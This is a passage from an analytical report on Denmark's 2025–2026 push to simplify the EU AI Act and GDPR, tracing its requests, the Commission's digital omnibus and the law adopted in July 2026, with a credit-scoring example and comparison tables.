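The request on AI literacy is easier to support. Since February 2025, Article 4 has required providers and deployers to take measures to give their staff a "sufficient" understanding of AI. Denmark wanted to replace this duty with non-binding guidance. It said companies misunderstood the rule and often did too much because they feared breaking it. Responding to a similar idea from the Commission, AK Europa said that staff without such knowledge cannot oversee AI properly. That is true, but Article 26 separately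 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. Dropping Article 4 would therefore mainly affect everyday uses, such as office staff drafting letters with a chatbot.

Denmark's remaining requests would not have removed any protection. Providers must consider whether a high-risk system could harm children or other vulnerable groups, and Denmark wanted guidance on who belongs to those groups. It also asked for flexible rules on regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test AI under an authority's supervision.

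### A start-up sells a credit-scoring system to a bank

Suppose a start-up with thirty employees sells a bank a system that scores people who apply for loans. The start-up is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Taking the Danish requests as the government wrote them, their duties would change as follows:

| Task | Original Act | Danish requests |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The start-up writes it before sale, in simplified form | The start-up provides it on request, and may be able to write it then |
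| Quality management | The start-up meets the full list of requirements, scaled to its size | The start-up may simplify some parts |
| Risk management and data quality | The start-up must meet Articles 9 and 10 | No change |
| Fundamental rights assessment | The bank completes it before first use and notifies the authority | None |
| Registration | The start-up registers the system before sale | None, or a shorter entry |
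| Report of a discriminatory result that breaks EU law | The start-up reports it within 15 days | No report under the AI Act |
| AI literacy | Both companies take measures for their staff | Both receive non-binding advice |

The start-up would still have to look for bias in its training data, and the bank would still need a data protection assessment under the GDPR. Discrimination law would not change either. Denmark could therefore fairly say it was keeping much of the Act's structure.

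Suppose that six months after launch, a bank employee notices that the system refuses applicants with foreign-sounding names more often than others with the same income and debts. Under the original Act, the bank should already have considered which groups the system might harm and decided how to handle complaints. If the bank identifies a serious incident, it must tell the start-up and the authority. The start-up must also report the incident, and the authority informs the equality body.

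Under the Danish requests, the AI Act would not require either company to report the discrimination to an authority, though the bank might well correct the error, if only to avoid a lawsuit. Removing that one point from the definition of a serious incident would nearly end incident reporting for credit scoring, because the other kinds involve death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious damage to property or the environment, which loan decisions rarely cause.

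Removing Article 27 would not directly help the start-up, whose costs Denmark stressed, because the article's duty falls on the bank, which can probably afford a compliance department. Simplifying quality management would help the start-up more, with less risk to applicants.

### Data protection and cookies

Denmark wanted to change the GDPR as well as the AI Act. In a non-paper (an informal position paper) of 4 July 2025, it proposed to remove the right to move personal data from one service to another and to stop requiring organisations to report certain simple data breaches to the regulator, according to *Denmark proposes GDPR and ePrivacy Directive revision* (Cooper, 2025). It also suggested exempting small companies from some data protection assessments or making the assessments simpler for them. Three months later, Denmark cited the GDPR assessment as a reason to drop the one in the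 AI Act. If the EU had followed both suggestions, some small companies might not have had to do either assessment.

The Danish Government was a little more cautious in October, asking the Commission to "reconsider" the right to move data. It also proposed removing people's right to learn what data an organisation holds on them when data processing falls below a minimum level. For a football club with a membership list, that might save volunteers some tedious work with little harm to anyone. The effect on other people would depend on where the EU set the limit, and Denmark did not suggest one.

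Denmark wanted to abolish consent banners for cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's device, when they are used for technical purposes or simple statistics. Companies would still need consent for marketing or for sharing data with others. The government overstated the problem when it said that all websites and apps currently need a banner, because the ePrivacy Directive already exempts cookies that are strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. Visitors would lose little privacy if a site counted them without asking, provided that sites did not track them under the label of "simple statistics".

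Denmark also wanted stricter rules for the firms that supply cookie banners. These firms would share legal responsibility with website owners and would have to offer lawful settings by default. If an owner tried to remove the "reject all" button, the supplier would have to warn that this was probably illegal.

To support its case, the government cited a figure of nearly €2 billion a year for Danish companies' compliance with the GDPR and related national laws. It attributed the figure to "a recent study" that it did not name, as it had done in its July response on EU data strategy (Danish Government, 2025). Without the study, readers cannot check which costs the researchers counted or whether companies would have protected some of the data anyway. The total also does not show how much any of the proposed changes would save.

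The figure also leaves out the benefits. CNIL, France's data protection authority, estimated in *Cybersecurity* (2025) that the GDPR's security rules had prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion in damage from cyber incidents such as identity theft across the EU. One cannot subtract this estimate from the Danish figure because it covers only one kind of benefit and a different area. A study described in Walsh's *GDPR reduced firms' data and computation use* gives some support to Denmark's approach. It suggests that costs would fall if the GDPR concentrated on the most sensitive data and exempted smaller businesses.

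When Denmark's justice minister, Peter Hummelgaard, raised the GDPR with his EU counterparts in Copenhagen on 23 July, they showed little interest in radical changes and preferred better guidance, according to Agence Europe's *Protection of personal data and competitiveness*. Michael McGrath, the EU's justice commissioner, said that businesses had also raised concerns. Many had invested heavily in complying with the GDPR, and he warned that reopening it could create uncertainty "contrary to the very aim of simplification itself".

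## How the Danish presidency handled the omnibus, and what became law

Denmark chaired the Council for more than four months before the European Commission proposed the omnibus. During that time, it could ask other governments what they wanted. The Commission wrote in *Digital omnibus om kunstig intelligens* (2025), the Danish version of its AI proposal, that it had sought governments' views in Council working parties in June and September 2025.

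### Raising the question of a pause

Danish officials raised the subject on 23 September, in a discussion note for the Council's working party on telecommunications. They confirmed that the standards for high-risk systems were late and asked whether this could justify a "pause". Agence Europe, which obtained the note, reported that the 27 governments were divided. In October, Stieffatre named five that supported pausing parts of the Act: Denmark, Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal. Others may have agreed privately, but five was far short of a qualified majority.

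At the Horsens meeting on 9 and 10 October, Stage Olsen invited governments to sign the Jutland Declaration, which calls for a European legal requirement to verify users' ages on social media and for measures against addictive design. According to the Council of the EU, 25 of the 27 member states signed it, along with two of the three non-EU countries present. A Danish official also showed the ministers the age-checking tool Denmark was introducing.

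The declaration is not binding, but it was quick progress for a cause that Denmark and five other countries had brought to the June meeting. Simplification came up over lunch, but Stage Olsen did not give the ministers a text to sign on it.

### The Commission's proposal

The Commission published the omnibus on 19 November. It accepted Denmark's complaint about late standards but did not propose a fixed extension. It proposed starting the high-risk rules only after it had confirmed that standards or other support were available. The rules would apply six months after that confirmation for Annex III uses such as hiring, and twelve months after it for AI in products. Without confirmation, they would start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

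If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the support was ready, the rules for hiring software would have started on 1 September 2027 and those for surgical robots on 1 March 2028. A company could have known only the latest possible start date in advance.

This was closer to the conditional postponement Stage Olsen had described to parliament in May than to the fixed extension her government requested in October. She spoke to Agence Europe in favour of a pause 40 days before the proposal, so her remarks do not show whether she liked the Commission's version.

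In its October response, the Danish Government also encouraged the Commission to carry out impact assessments of regulatory burdens before introducing or changing rules. The Commission did not carry one out for the AI omnibus, arguing that the changes were technical and left no policy options it could meaningfully compare.

Instead, the Commission published a staff working document, which relied in many places on its assessments for the original Act. The Commission put the possible savings at about €297 million to €433 million and described the document as analysing the proposal's positive effects. It did not expect the proposal to change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the requirements would stay the same. That overlooks people whom companies assess with high-risk systems before the requirements start.

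The claim that there were no options to compare is weak, because Denmark had suggested a fixed extension five weeks earlier and lawmakers later chose fixed dates. Time pressure was a better excuse. The high-risk rules were due to start in less than nine months, and a full assessment might have left no time to postpone them. But this applied only to the postponement. The Commission could have put its permanent changes to registration and staff training in a later proposal and assessed them properly.

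Denmark does not seem to have pressed the point. Its general comments on the draft in February 2026 did not mention the missing assessment.

### Who held the file

The Council meets in different formations depending on the subject. Stage Olsen chaired the telecommunications ministers, but they did not negotiate the omnibus. In *Simplification and digitalisation* (Council of the EU, 2025), a background paper for their December meeting, the presidency wrote that the General Affairs Council would deal with it. That formation usually brings together European affairs ministers. Denmark's was Marie Bjerre, who had been digital minister before Stage Olsen.

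The Antici Group (Simplification), made up of diplomats from the member states' missions in Brussels, handled the detailed work. The telecommunications experts who had discussed a pause in September therefore did not lead on the text that would introduce one.

The presidency's two other questions for the telecommunications ministers on 5 December were which laws the fitness check should examine first, and how governments could apply and enforce the existing rules with less work for companies. It called the omnibus "an important first step".

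The ministers welcomed the proposal but said that simplification should not lead to deregulation or weaken essential protection of privacy and fundamental rights, according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 5 December 2025* (2025). Tar (2025), in *EU digital simplification package needs to lead to clearer rules, ministers urge*, reported that governments were still worried about overlapping duties and warned against weakening national security.

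Stage Olsen missed that meeting, so the line on deregulation is the ministers' collective position, not a quotation from her. It is also vague enough for governments with opposite aims to support, because the ministers did not say how to distinguish simplification from deregulation. For example, Denmark could describe replacing companies' fundamental rights assessments with outside supervision as simplification, while a civil rights group could call the same change deregulation.

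According to the register entry in the Austrian Parliament's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission presented the AI omnibus to the Antici Group of diplomats on 15 December. The Danish presidency had circulated a note on the proposal on 9 December, and Austria and other governments had already sent comments. Cyprus took over the presidency on 1 January and had produced a second compromise text by 18 February.

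### Chairing a debate while taking part in it

Other governments expect the presidency to seek compromise, not push its own position. Denmark did both within three weeks in the autumn of 2025. Its officials asked the member states on 23 September whether a pause was justified. Stage Olsen told the press on 10 October that it was, and her government asked the Commission for "at least a year" on 14 October.

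Denmark has a reasonable defence. The Commission had invited anyone to respond to its consultation, and the Council had no proposal to negotiate yet. A country does not give up its own interests when it chairs the Council, and Stage Olsen had made her view public in May, before the presidency began, so her colleagues were unlikely to be misled. The Danish requests were also public, since parliament received them on 16 October and MLex's *Danish proposals to simplify EU digital rules include AI law requirements delay* (2025) publicised them on 3 November.

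But the chair decides which questions governments discuss and writes the first draft of what they agree. Denmark's influence is easier to see in a smaller matter, the EU's digital identity wallet, an app people can use to prove who they are. In October the Danish government supported a "wallet-by-default" principle, meaning EU laws should use the app wherever it adds value. On 5 December the ministers endorsed a "wallet-by-default" approach "where and when appropriate" in the Council of the EU's *Conclusions on European Competitiveness in the Digital Decade* (2025).

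In its background paper for the same meeting, the presidency also suggested that the fitness check look at thresholds and a more risk-based approach. Denmark had asked for both in its response on the GDPR.

None of this was improper, since Denmark was not the first to propose the wallet principle and any government could have objected to the wording. But it shows that a presidency can put ideas it favours into a common text. Denmark did not get a pause into the December conclusions. The ministers only promised to work swiftly on simplification, and in the next paragraph they stressed the importance of impact assessments.

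Giving the omnibus to the General Affairs Council reduced Stage Olsen's conflict of roles, but Denmark still had one because the presidency also ran the Antici Group's work. However, little time was left after the Commission's presentation, so Danish diplomats had few chances to favour their own government's requests.

### From movable dates to fixed ones

Negotiators dropped the Commission's movable start date. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* reports that the EU's data protection authorities, in a joint opinion in January, accepted some delay but warned that "moveable" deadlines could undermine legal certainty and affect fundamental rights.

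Cyprus proposed fixed dates instead, and Denmark agreed. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Denmark wrote that a targeted extension of the deadlines "should remain the main objective of the omnibus". That was a more modest aim than the deletions it had listed in October. Stage Olsen was on leave by then.

Denmark also wanted the Commission's guidance available at least six months before the high-risk rules start. The final law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not guarantee this. Lawmakers wrote in the recitals that support should be in place "in due time". They gave the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale, three months before the rules for Annex III uses begin.

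Lawmakers kept the latest start dates in the Commission's proposal and removed the possibility of an earlier start. The fixed dates let companies plan, but they do not solve the problem that led to the delay. If the standard on data quality is still missing in December 2027, the rules will start anyway, as they would have under the Commission's proposal, unless lawmakers change the date again.

The most difficult dispute at the end was over whether to move whole product laws, such as the one on machinery, out of the AI Act's main regime, so that manufacturers would follow only the rules for their own sector. Some negotiators wanted this, but Denmark, Slovenia and Spain opposed it in an undated paper, *Simplification Without Deregulation*. They asked the presidency to uphold the Council's negotiating mandate, so they must have written the paper after the Council agreed its position in 2026.

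The three governments argued that two laws can both aim to make products safe and still require very different things. The machinery rules, for example, do not require manufacturers to manage the quality of training data. The governments also pointed out that each sector would need new standards, which could repeat the delay the omnibus was meant to address.

These are good arguments, but they fit poorly with Denmark's October requests. The paper lists registration and incident reporting among the "key" duties that manufacturers would escape. About six months earlier, Denmark had proposed abolishing or shortening the registration duty and deleting part of the definition of a serious incident. Registration was also a poor example, because Article 49 applies to Annex III uses, not to AI in products as such.

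Denmark did not get its way on machinery but won some safeguards. The law moves machinery out of the AI Act's main regime, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission may limit duties under the Act only where sector rules give equivalent or higher protection. The three governments had warned against a looser test based on "the same objectives".

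Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April, but disagreements over the product list delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached agreement on 7 May. Stage Olsen left office on 3 June, before Parliament or the Council had given final approval. Parliament approved the agreement on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release. The Council approved it on 29 June. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 27 July as the date the law entered into force, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started.

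### What Denmark asked for and what it got

| Danish request, October 2025 | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Adopted law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start the high-risk rules at least a year later | Start them when support is ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (products) | Start them on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| Small firms provide technical documentation only on request | Keep the duty; let somewhat larger firms use the simplified form too | As the Commission proposed |
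| Let all small and medium-sized firms simplify quality management | Yes | Yes, unless the firm has partner or linked companies |
| Remove the fundamental rights impact assessment for companies | Keep it; publish guidelines and a template | Keep it; let deployers reuse parts of their GDPR assessment |
| Stop treating breaches of fundamental rights law as serious incidents | No change; publish guidance on reporting | No change |
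| Make AI literacy voluntary for companies | Yes; the Commission and governments encourage it | No; companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
| Abolish or shorten registration | Abolish it for Annex III systems that the provider considers not high-risk | Keep it; shorten the entry for those systems |
| Keep the rules on sandboxes flexible | Add an EU-level sandbox and allow more real-world testing | Broadly as proposed; national sandboxes are due by August 2027 |

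Denmark got the delay it sought and most of the relief on quality management. The delay was four months longer than Denmark's minimum for Annex III uses and exactly a year for products. Denmark did not get the deletions it sought, which would have removed checks on how companies treat people.

For the fundamental rights assessment, lawmakers chose a solution close to the one Denmark had suggested for the public sector. A bank can copy the relevant parts of its GDPR assessment into the new one or refer to them, and the EU's AI Office must supply a questionnaire. The bank avoids duplicate writing but must still consider possible harm before it scores the first applicant.

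Lawmakers also rejected two of the Commission's proposed cuts, keeping both duties in a lighter form. The data protection authorities had advised against ending registration for systems that providers consider not high-risk, because it would reduce accountability and public trust, as Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains. They also wanted companies to keep their duty on AI literacy. A provider that decides its Annex III system is not high-risk must still register it and publicly state which of the Act's exemptions it relies on, but no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons. Authorities can ask for the full assessment.

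A change to Article 77 makes Denmark's preferred model, supervision by equality bodies and similar authorities, look less attractive. These bodies now request documents through the market surveillance authority, although they keep any direct powers they have under other laws. If lawmakers had also deleted the companies' assessments, the files that equality bodies obtained this way would have contained less information.

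The omnibus changes little for the start-up that sells credit-scoring software to a bank, apart from the date and the paperwork. The start-up and the bank keep their main duties under the original Act, but those duties do not apply until 2 December 2027.

### Did the law only buy time?

Companies that had hoped for cheaper rules can fairly complain that the law mainly delayed the existing ones. It keeps the requirements on risk management, logging and human oversight, so companies will start paying most of the yearly cost in December 2027 instead of August 2026.

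For some systems, however, the delay can become a lasting exemption. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the later start date lets more systems qualify. If the start-up sells its software to one bank on 1 December 2027, it can later sell the same version to other banks without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but the banks' systems have no such deadline.

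In *AI Omnibus*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law expects providers to rush non-compliant systems to market before the deadline. Providers do have an incentive to do this, but its strength will depend on how often they need to change their products. A firm that regularly redesigns its scoring model will lose the exemption sooner than one that leaves an old model running.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) goes further and argues that the Commission should never have proposed the omnibus. EDRi calls it a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply" and says it encourages industry to lobby for more. However, lawmakers kept several safeguards that Denmark had asked them to remove. EDRi's worry about precedent is harder to dismiss, because the EU has now shown that it will reopen a digital law before companies have had to follow its main rules.

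From 2 December 2026, the law also bans AI systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Neither Denmark nor the Commission had proposed this in 2025. Spain had pressed for a new ban during the Council's work. Finland warned in February that adding prohibitions could delay the omnibus, but lawmakers adopted the omnibus in time with the ban included.

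The data omnibus moved much more slowly. Negotiations on it had not started in spring 2026, and members of Parliament reportedly disagreed about who should handle it, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*. The law adopted that summer amends the AI Act and the EU's aviation and machinery rules. It does not change the GDPR or the rules on cookies, so it did not enact Denmark's requests on personal data and consent banners.
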